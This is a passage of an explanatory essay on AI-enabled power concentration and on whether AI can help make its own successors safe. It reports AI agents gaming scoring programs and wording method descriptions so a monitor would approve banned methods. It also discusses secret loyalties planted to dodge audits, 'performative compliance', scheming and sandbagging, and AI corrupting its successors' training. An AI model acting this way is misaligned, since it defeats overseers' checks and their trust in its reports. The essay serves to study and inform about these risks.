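In his April 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that people using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than loss of control. He expects such a regime to be harder to overthrow than fascist or Soviet governments were, because its rulers could use AI to monitor everyone, influence public opinion and find opponents early.

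But Bengio changed his ranking because he became more hopeful about preventing loss of control. He now sees the Scientist AI as a technical way to do it, though it has to work and companies have to use it. In the same interview, he said companies were on course to let untrusted AI systems design their successors, which he called a crazy and dangerous bet. His ranking therefore makes most sense if companies adopt his method or something equally safe. Someone who doubts that they will could agree with him about dictatorship and still consider loss of control more likely.

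Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research regard loss of control as an urgent danger. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Companies are nevertheless giving AI more of the work of building and testing new models, and some expect to automate the whole process in 2027 or 2028. A misaligned AI doing this work could corrupt its successors' training or falsify their test results. Each generation could then be more capable than the last and still misaligned.

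Britain's AI Security Institute raised similar concerns in November 2026, writing that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

The two dangers can also make each other worse. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong argued that attempting such a coup would make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI and have few people left to check on it. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but probably not a desperate or overconfident one.

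Aguirre is more hopeful about the systems he calls Tool AI. In *Keep The Future Human*, he argues that decent institutions can probably manage these systems if people have the will and use AI tools to help. But he was writing about AI comparable to the best systems of early 2025, and today's are far more capable. He also assumes that governments will prevent companies from building AGI.

Courts and newspapers can use AI to investigate abuses, and most armed forces in established democracies have a long tradition of staying out of politics. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that these existing safeguards will be enough, because many legal checks work by threatening individual officials with prosecution or dismissal. Those threats deter much less when an AI does the official's work, unless the law holds someone else responsible.

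### Bengio's treaty

Bengio concludes that technical safety isn't enough and that countries also need to agree on how to share power over AI. His simplest version of a treaty has three terms:

1. Countries that develop advanced AI do so safely.
2. They do not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily.
3. They share its benefits.

He would start with a group of countries, probably democracies, and hopes the whole world will eventually take part. He also wants control of the strongest AI spread among many parties, since one or two companies or governments could abuse it.

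The ban on domination would be hard to apply to trade. A country whose companies used AI to make better and cheaper goods might dominate foreign markets without intending any harm. The treaty also mainly protects countries from one another, and none of its three terms clearly forbids a government from using AI against its own citizens. Giving many parties a say in how countries use AI would help, but only if they could stop a government that ignored them.

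### AI that puts the law first

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building a safeguard into the AI itself. In government and other high-stakes work, an AI agent would obey its operator only within the law. Human employees already have no duty to follow unlawful instructions, and soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders. The AI would have legal duties but no rights, and the government would have to show that the AI reliably followed the law before using it.

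Placing duties on something that isn't a legal person would have some precedent. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares AI agents to certain British and Spanish investment funds, which are not legal persons but have their own assets, need a regulator's approval and can face penalties.

One objection is that an AI is only a tool, and nobody blames a knife for a stabbing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. This answer works for a general model that can recognize what its operator is doing, but not for a face-recognition program that receives two photographs and returns a score, because the photographs don't show whether the police have a warrant. Engineers would have to add a separate check outside the program, such as requiring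 a judge's digital signature for each search.

Law-following makes an AI less useful to anyone who wants to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to a tax on the operator's goals, and expect strong demand for "AI henchmen", which obey their operators regardless of the law. They therefore want governments to require AIs in some roles to follow the law, rather than leaving it to the market.

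Following the law is also hard to define when a leader can change the law. In 1933, Germany's Enabling Act allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament. An AI that followed the letter of the law would probably have obeyed those laws. One that followed the purpose of the constitution might have resisted, but it would have needed to make its own political judgements. Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the disagreements about values that law-following was supposed to avoid. Laws can also be out of date or reflect the prejudices of powerful groups.

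Even good laws may not fit AI, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out. An action that is harmless when a person does it can be harmful when AI does it much faster or on a much larger scale. For example, a police officer may write down the number plate of a passing car, but a system that records every car in the country reveals where everyone goes.

No one can yet be sure that a model will follow the law outside tests. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an AI appears lawful while people are checking and breaks the law when they stop. A model could also wrongly refuse lawful requests. If all of a government's AI agents run on the same model and it misreads an emergency law, they might all refuse to help evacuate a flooded town.

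Governments could instead ban AI from sensitive jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but note that citizens would miss out on better services and that officials may need AI to supervise private AI companies. A ban also works only while the leader obeys it. Law-following AI has the same problem, because anyone who can retrain the model can train it to stop following the law.

### Looking for hidden loyalties

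Audits are supposed to catch this kind of tampering. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested such audits on models that behaved normally except in narrow circumstances, when they encouraged extreme actions to benefit a particular politician. The auditors could question the models but not look inside them.

Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured found nothing, even when they knew what triggered the behaviour. When they knew the politician, their best method exposed the loyalty in only 17% of attempts.

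A hidden loyalty in an AI is hard to find without knowing whom it benefits. Suppose there are 500 possible beneficiaries and 200 possible triggers, which gives 100,000 combinations. An auditor who tests 1,000 at random has a 1% chance of including the right one. Someone who knows the beneficiary needs to test only 200. Real loyalties may be harder to find, because a model may not act on a loyalty every time its trigger occurs.

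False alarms are another problem. When auditors knew both the politician and the trigger, even some unmodified models gave answers that looked loyal. Lamerton and Roger therefore compared how a model treated different politicians in the same situation, which made the favouritism easier to see.

Checking the training data worked better. Another AI read samples of the data and often picked out the suspicious examples, although it was less precise when they were rare. But auditors need the company's permission to see its data, and a company with something to hide could show them a clean copy. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that harmless-looking data can sometimes pass on a trait, and that someone with access to training might tamper with the monitors.

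They advise developers to treat the training process as a security problem and to apply access rules to executives as well as junior staff. They recommend that governments buy AI from several companies and get the tools to test it from someone else. Auditors looking for a hidden loyalty also have an advantage over those looking for other hidden goals, because a loyalty has a beneficiary. Relatively few people or countries have the means and motive to plant one, so auditors can start with the likeliest.

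### Dividing control

Rules that require several people's approval restore some of the protection that a large workforce used to provide. Suppose each of five people has a 20% chance of approving an abusive use of AI and a 90% chance of approving a legitimate one. If they decide independently, the approval rule makes a large difference:

| Who must approve | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a legitimate use goes ahead |
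|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 90% |
| Any three of the five | 6% | 99% |
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |

Requiring everyone to agree prevents nearly all abuse but also blocks many good uses. A majority rule is a reasonable compromise for most decisions, and a government might require unanimity for the most dangerous ones. But the figures are valid only if the five people decide independently. If a president can appoint and dismiss all of them, five approvals may give little more protection than one. Requiring several approvals also slows decisions, which could be harmful during an attack.

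Buying AI from several companies works similarly, because someone who corrupted one model would have to corrupt the others too. It costs more, and models trained on similar data may share the same weaknesses. Davidson and colleagues also propose giving several independent parties access to the strongest capabilities, so that courts and legislatures, for example, have AI as good as the government's. But each extra party would add another opportunity for theft or misuse.

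*Keep The Future Human* suggests that governments, nonprofit organisations or very large groups of citizens could own AI, under a legal duty to serve the public. A state fund could also use taxes on AI companies to buy shares in them and pay dividends to citizens. Dividends would spread the money but not the power to decide what the AI does. Government ownership would transfer that power to the state, which would offer little protection against an ambitious president. Public ownership would protect people better if parliament and the courts could supervise the owner.

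### Giving everyone the weights

Releasing a model's weights prevents any one group from keeping the model to itself. Citizens and rival companies could use it without anyone's permission, and independent researchers could examine its internal activity for signs of a hidden loyalty. They might not find one, but they would have a better chance than if they could only ask the model questions.

But a downloaded model's usefulness depends on the computers that run it. A government with a million AI chips can run far more copies than a newspaper with ten, so their power would still be very unequal. Aguirre also compares AI with operating systems, where Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate despite free alternatives.

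Open weights also conflict with law-following, because people can remove an open model's safeguards. A leader whose usual supplier insists on lawful AI could download an open model and train it to follow unlawful orders. Openness is a good remedy for exclusive access to AI, but it does little against a leader who already controls an army or a large police force.

### Which humans should be in control?

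Governments often describe their aim as keeping AI under human control. On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on the subject in 2027. As 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records, he proposed four guardrails:

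- AI does what "we" want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The word "we" could mean the public, a government or the company that runs the AI. Burnham partly answered this by saying that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he also wanted human control "at every level" of AI development, which would include engineers and managers as well as ministers.

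His main concern was AI that improves itself without people, and his proposals suit that danger. Independent checks might also uncover a company's hidden loyalty. But those checks apply to developers, and none of the four guardrails clearly limits what an elected government may do with an AI that obeys it. *Law-Following AI* warns about elected leaders who try to become dictators.

Other leaders have left similar questions open. The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* reports that Indian prime minister Narendra Modi told the G20 summit in November 2025 that responsibility for decisions must remain with "human beings". He did not specify which ones. The misuses he wanted to ban were deepfakes, crime and terrorism.

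Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, came closer to naming the danger of concentrated power. In the *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026), he warned that removing AI's guardrails completely could leave wealth and power "in fewer hands".

In September 2026, US president Donald Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the United States already has one.

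## Can a capable AI help to make its own deployment safe?

In 2012, the Singularity Institute was developing a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning an agent whose goals are good for people. Karnofsky argued that year in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, in the part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that a tool-AGI might help so much with this problem that it would make all earlier theory moot. Developers could inspect the tool's reasoning and use it to test a goal safely before giving that goal to an agent. For example, they could ask what an agent that scores points for deliveries would do if someone reached for its stop button. The tool would predict that the agent disables the button, without anyone having to build the agent.

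Karnofsky had made a similar argument a year earlier in his published conversation with Tallinn. He expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence itself, a person working with a computer would surpass unaided people before a computer could do so alone. Working on AGI safety in 2011 therefore seemed to him like designing Facebook before the internet. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster above 10%, so even tools that might prove useless were better than waiting. Dario Amodei, who also took part and now heads Anthropic, doubted that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would apply to what happened.

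A tool can make earlier safety work unnecessary only if people build and use it before anyone builds an agent dangerous enough to need that work.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave the Scientist AI a similar role. They want it to help people find out whether they can build a reliably safe superintelligent agent, and if so, how. People would use its predictions to choose the experiments likely to reduce their uncertainty most, for instance about how networks acquire goals. Bengio and colleagues would not trust an ordinary agent with this research, because it could propose code with a back door that nobody can detect. The main reason they see for building a superintelligent agent at all is that people may need it as a defence against a rogue one.

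### Research, checking and advice

A capable AI could help in three ways. It could do safety research, such as looking for a training method that makes models more honest. It could check answers and actions, as LawZero's guardrail is meant to do. Or it could advise people on whether to deploy a system, to whom, and with what limits.

An AI's mistakes in research are usually the easiest to recover from, because people can test a new training method before relying on it. If the AI misses a fault when checking an action, that one bad action goes through. People may not notice its bad advice about deployment until the system is in use.

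At present, people write this kind of advice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Karnofsky was one of the four main authors. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, an independent evaluator. An AI could draft such a report, but readers would need the outside review at least as much.

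Predictions also can't settle how much risk is acceptable when deploying a model. Suppose a tool estimates a 2% chance of a serious accident if a company releases a model to everyone, and 1% if it starts with a thousand customers. Even if both figures are exactly right, people still have to decide whether 1% is low enough.

### Who vouches for the adviser?

The obvious objection is that this is circular. If people don't yet know whether an AI is trustworthy, they can't find out by asking it, and they can rely on its opinion of other systems only as far as they already trust it.

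Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is safe, and asks its current model. If the current model is honest, it gives the right answer 95% of the time. If it is dishonest, it always answers "safe". The value of a favourable answer then depends on how likely the company thought it was that the adviser was honest:

| Chance that the adviser is honest | Chance that the next model is safe, after the answer "safe" |
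|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 0% | 50% |

In this example, only an honest adviser would answer "dangerous", so after that answer the chance that the next model is safe falls to 5%, however little the company trusted the adviser beforehand. A real adviser might raise false alarms for reasons of its own, but people can often investigate an alarm. An untrusted AI is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out.

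The problem grows when each AI system helps to check the next. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes such a plan. People first confirm that one AI agent isn't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. That agent then helps to show that its successor isn't scheming, and each successor does the same for the next. If each of ten such judgements has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Each agent must also do research that others can assess, or nobody will know how far to trust its verdict.

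A tool without goals would have no motive to lie, but people would still need a reason to believe that it has no goals. LawZero offers a mathematical argument about how it trains the system. The argument doesn't depend on anything the system says, so people can use it without already trusting the system, but only as far as its assumptions hold for a real network.

### Checking can be easier than producing

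The best reply to the circularity objection is that people sometimes don't need to trust the adviser, because they can check the advice themselves. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 2,021 takes some trial and error. But if somebody suggests 43 and 47, one multiplication confirms the answer, whether or not that person is honest.

Mathematical proofs work this way if written in a language that a computer can check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 45% of them came with checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For the rest, readers had to rely on human review or trust the model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error, which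 is a kind of mistake that a proof checker catches if it breaks the proof.

However, a proof checker can't tell whether somebody proved the right statement. Lean, a widely used checker, has a type of number that cannot be negative, and for these numbers 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose an engineer wants to show that an AI agent can never overdraw a bank account, and asks for a proof that

balance − payment ≥ 0.

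The statement is always true for this type of number, so Lean would accept the proof even if the agent could pay out £5 from an account that holds £3. The engineer has to notice that the formula doesn't mean what it seems to mean, and this gets harder as the property becomes less like arithmetic and more like "harms no one".

Most safety research doesn't consist of proofs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. Normal science relies on experiments or on mathematics. Conceptual research has neither, so people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy. Adding proofs that a computer can check gives a rough scale:

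| Kind of work | How people can check it | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A computer-checked proof | Run the checker | The theorem isn't the one they need |
| A higher score on an honesty test | Repeat the test with new questions | The test doesn't measure honesty in real use |
| An experiment on how models acquire goals | Repeat it and vary the conditions | The result doesn't hold for larger models |
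| A judgement that an unprecedented system will stay honest | Argue about it | A mistaken assumption that everyone shares |

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about experiments because people have a good record of evaluating them. AI could do a lot of experimental work, including research into better ways to check other AI, and those methods would then help with the conceptual questions. Companies also have a commercial reason to develop good checks, because they need them for their ordinary products.

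Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, because safety experiments rarely measure what people care about. A developer cannot put a possibly hostile system in charge of something important to see whether it behaves safely. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or deliberately flawed small models, and then judge how well the results apply to the real system. Physicists believed for decades that light waves travel through an invisible "ether", but this did little harm before experiments and a better theory corrected them. A company that wrongly believes a powerful AI is safe may not get a chance to correct its mistake.

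### Judging the answer or its source

People also judge work by where it came from. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because reputable professors wrote it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a detailed alibi, partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent so many consistent details. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence, which could easily invent such details.

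Evidence about whether an AI is a reliable source has to come from studying its behaviour or its internal activity. Researchers can train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that they can still grade, and use the results to predict how well it will do on problems they can't grade. But this doesn't work for an AI that deliberately behaves well until the grading stops.

AI can also help human reviewers evaluate work, an approach called scalable oversight. One AI might break a long argument into short steps for people to check, or two AIs might debate it in front of a judge. This should extend what people can check, but nobody knows how far. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the work were divided into small tasks and AI systems debated the main points.

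Training an AI on reviewers' approval can make its remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose a model's reports contain 10 obvious errors, which reviewers would notice 90% of the time, and 10 subtle ones, which they would notice only 10% of the time. If training removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers notice it, one obvious error and nine subtle ones remain.

| | Before training | After training |
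|---|---|---|
| Errors in total | 20 | 10 |
| Errors that reviewers notice | 10 | 1.8 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 10 | 8.2 |

The reports have improved, but much less than the reviewers would think. They see 82% fewer errors, but the number they miss has fallen by only 18%. Bowkis and colleagues add that an AI may make mistakes that reviewers don't expect because no person would make them. In their example, a research agent puts a secret test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see what the test is for.

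### Two checks or one?

A developer who can't check every answer by hand might ask another AI to do it. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a second copy of the Scientist AI could check the first when the stakes are high. How much this helps depends on whether the two copies make the same mistakes.

Suppose each check misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, a fault gets past both with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But suppose there is a blind spot, a share *b* of all faults that neither check can ever detect. Each check then misses just enough of the remaining faults to bring its total to 10%. If those other misses are independent, the share of faults that gets past both is

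*b* + (0.1 − *b*)<sup>2</sup> / (1 − *b*).

| Faults in the shared blind spot | Faults missed by each check | Faults missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 9% | 10% | 9.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

A developer who knows only that each check misses 10% can't tell which row applies. Adding a third or fourth copy barely helps in the lower rows, because no number of copies can reduce the total below *b*.

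Two copies of the same model will share many blind spots, since they have the same parameters and training data. If a hazard, such as an unrecorded drug interaction, has left no trace in the data, both copies will miss it. A second copy can still catch random slips, and in Bengio and colleagues' proposal it has a different task, which is to assess whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm.

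The same problem affects bodies of research. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an AI has written ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. Suppose the successor is scheming, and each paper had a 30% chance of missing this. If the papers were independent, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. But if they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that hides scheming, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%. Even if each paper is correct given its assumptions, treating them as independent would make us far too confident that the successor isn't scheming.

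Different companies' models, human reviewers and ordinary measuring instruments are less likely to miss the same faults. Developers can also plant known faults and count how many get past both checks, instead of measuring each check separately. This would show which row of the table applies, at least for the kinds of fault they planted.

### AI agents as safety researchers

Anthropic has tested whether its Claude models can do safety research that a computer can score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of nine Claude agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People face a similar problem when they have to supervise an AI more capable than they are.

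Their measure is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible student's score − teacher's score).

The best possible student is the same strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak teacher scored 60% and the best possible student 80%, a method that brought the student to 70% would recover half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of questions about which chatbot reply people prefer. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Understanding and verifying the agents' methods also took the researchers far less time than inventing them would have, which supports the claim that checking work is easier than producing it.

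The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers to a scoring program as often as they liked, so an agent would change a single answer, submit again, and see from the new score which version was right. On programming questions, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge and got the answers without using the teacher.

One of the agents' best methods brought no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The researchers suspect they applied it poorly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

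A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score from a separate program.

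The design made cheating harder than in April. Each problem had three to five public tests, and the agents never saw the test questions. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. Another test stayed hidden to check whether the improvement was real. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before it ran.

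The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem, and improved scores on the hidden test in all ten cases. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven.

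The comparison with humans favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing a result, while the reported method for each problem was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals, but according to Anthropic, Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Cost may matter more than either figure, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

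The treatment also made the models worse at following instructions. The trained models scored lower than the originals on a test of this in all ten cases, and by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points in five of them. These methods still passed the safeguard against lost abilities because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The study then had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on this, and its roughly 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the stronger model's score on the same automated audit that produced the 65% figure, whereas the main study used that audit as an independent test.

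Claude models also did much of the checking. In the main study, a Claude model questioned the trained models in these audits and graded their replies. The monitor that looked for cheating used Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents it watched. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these, agents tried to get a lucky score by rerunning the same method. In others, they planned how to word their descriptions so that the monitor would approve a banned method. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but accepts that future models might not. If Claude models share a blind spot, neither the monitor nor the audits would reveal it. The public tests are better evidence, since other researchers wrote them and some are scored by fixed rules.

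These agents were not tools in Karnofsky's sense, because they wrote and ran their own experiments. But their freedom was limited, because they worked on one problem with a fixed budget, and a separate program scored the result. People could have approved each of the 1,601 methods instead, but that would have made the research much slower.

### How much of the research can AI do alone?

Most research has no built-in score. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finished without further help the tasks its researchers gave them.

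| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the increase since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegated.

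These figures cover all of OpenAI's research, not just safety. When the company asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its two latest models came from, those who monitor safety credited people with every idea they named. Some who worked on the first stage of training said the newer model's ideas had emerged in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

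TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. If a person must read every result closely to find the failures, a 46% success rate saves much less than 46% of the work. OpenAI's staff spent 77% more working weeks on safety in September than in January, so AI had not yet reduced the need for human safety researchers.

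### Should an AI work on its successor?

In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio argued against letting untrusted AI design its successors because such AI is hard to test. Models can often detect when they are being tested, so one that seems honest may be pretending. He would require very strong evidence before letting any AI do this work. Wiblin expected companies to fall well short of that standard. He thought they would most likely fully automate their research and feel reassured because an AI monitoring itself had flagged nothing.

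The laboratories argue that safety research has to keep pace with other research. If AI makes other research ten times as fast while safety research continues at human speed, safety researchers will have about five weeks to do what now takes them a year. Anthropic expects it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly once Claude is better at safety research than the best human researchers.

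Carlsmith also argues that if people could work out by themselves how to build a safe superintelligence, they could build a safe AI that does research as well as the best human experts, because that should be no harder. With its help they would probably finish sooner. If the full problem is too hard for people alone, the less capable AI may be their only way to solve it. Carlsmith accepts that some people dispute the assumption that a safe AI is no harder to build when it is less capable. The argument also shows only that this route exists, and developers in a hurry could still mistake a dangerous AI for a safe one and put it to work.

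A scheming AI could ruin the plan by sabotaging its research or by doing worse work than it is capable of, which is hard to detect when nobody knows how good the work could have been. Carlsmith thinks developers might still get useful results from such a system if they can check its output very well, but he finds the prospect frightening.

The two sides disagree less about tasks that people can check. Bengio's objection has little force against an AI that proves a theorem, as long as people understand the theorem's statement. It is strongest against an AI that chooses how to train its successor and then judges the result. The experiment with Sonnet 5 falls between these cases. The model could only supply examples, and a person who spent a minute on each could read all 2,400 in a working week. But harmless-looking data can pass on a hidden trait, so reading the examples would not rule out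 tampering.

The laboratories don't claim to have solved the problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it doesn't know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, adds that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

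A slowdown would reduce the pressure to rely on systems that nobody can yet check. Carlsmith supports a slowdown too, but he worries that a long global pause would be hard to achieve and wants to automate safety research in case that pause doesn't happen.

### Advice that nobody has to take

Suppose all of this works, and a company has a tool that estimates the dangers of a new model perfectly. The company still has to ask for the estimate, and it might not if a bad answer would delay a product or have to be reported to regulators. It might also ask a narrower question, such as whether the model is likely to cause an accident in its first month, and get an accurate and reassuring answer.

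A company that asks the right question can still ignore the answer. If the tool estimates a 5% chance of disaster, managers may decide that a rival will release something similar next week anyway, so going first would hardly change the risk to the world. Several companies could each reason this way and together take a risk that none would have chosen alone.

In 2012, Karnofsky described a developer too reckless to bother with safety theory. Such a developer would be no more likely to consult a tool. Karnofsky had raised a related danger a year earlier, when he told Tallinn that an extremely good predictor would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about the program itself.

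Bengio accepts a similar limit for the Scientist AI. Someone who wants AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, or simply tell the system to fend for itself.
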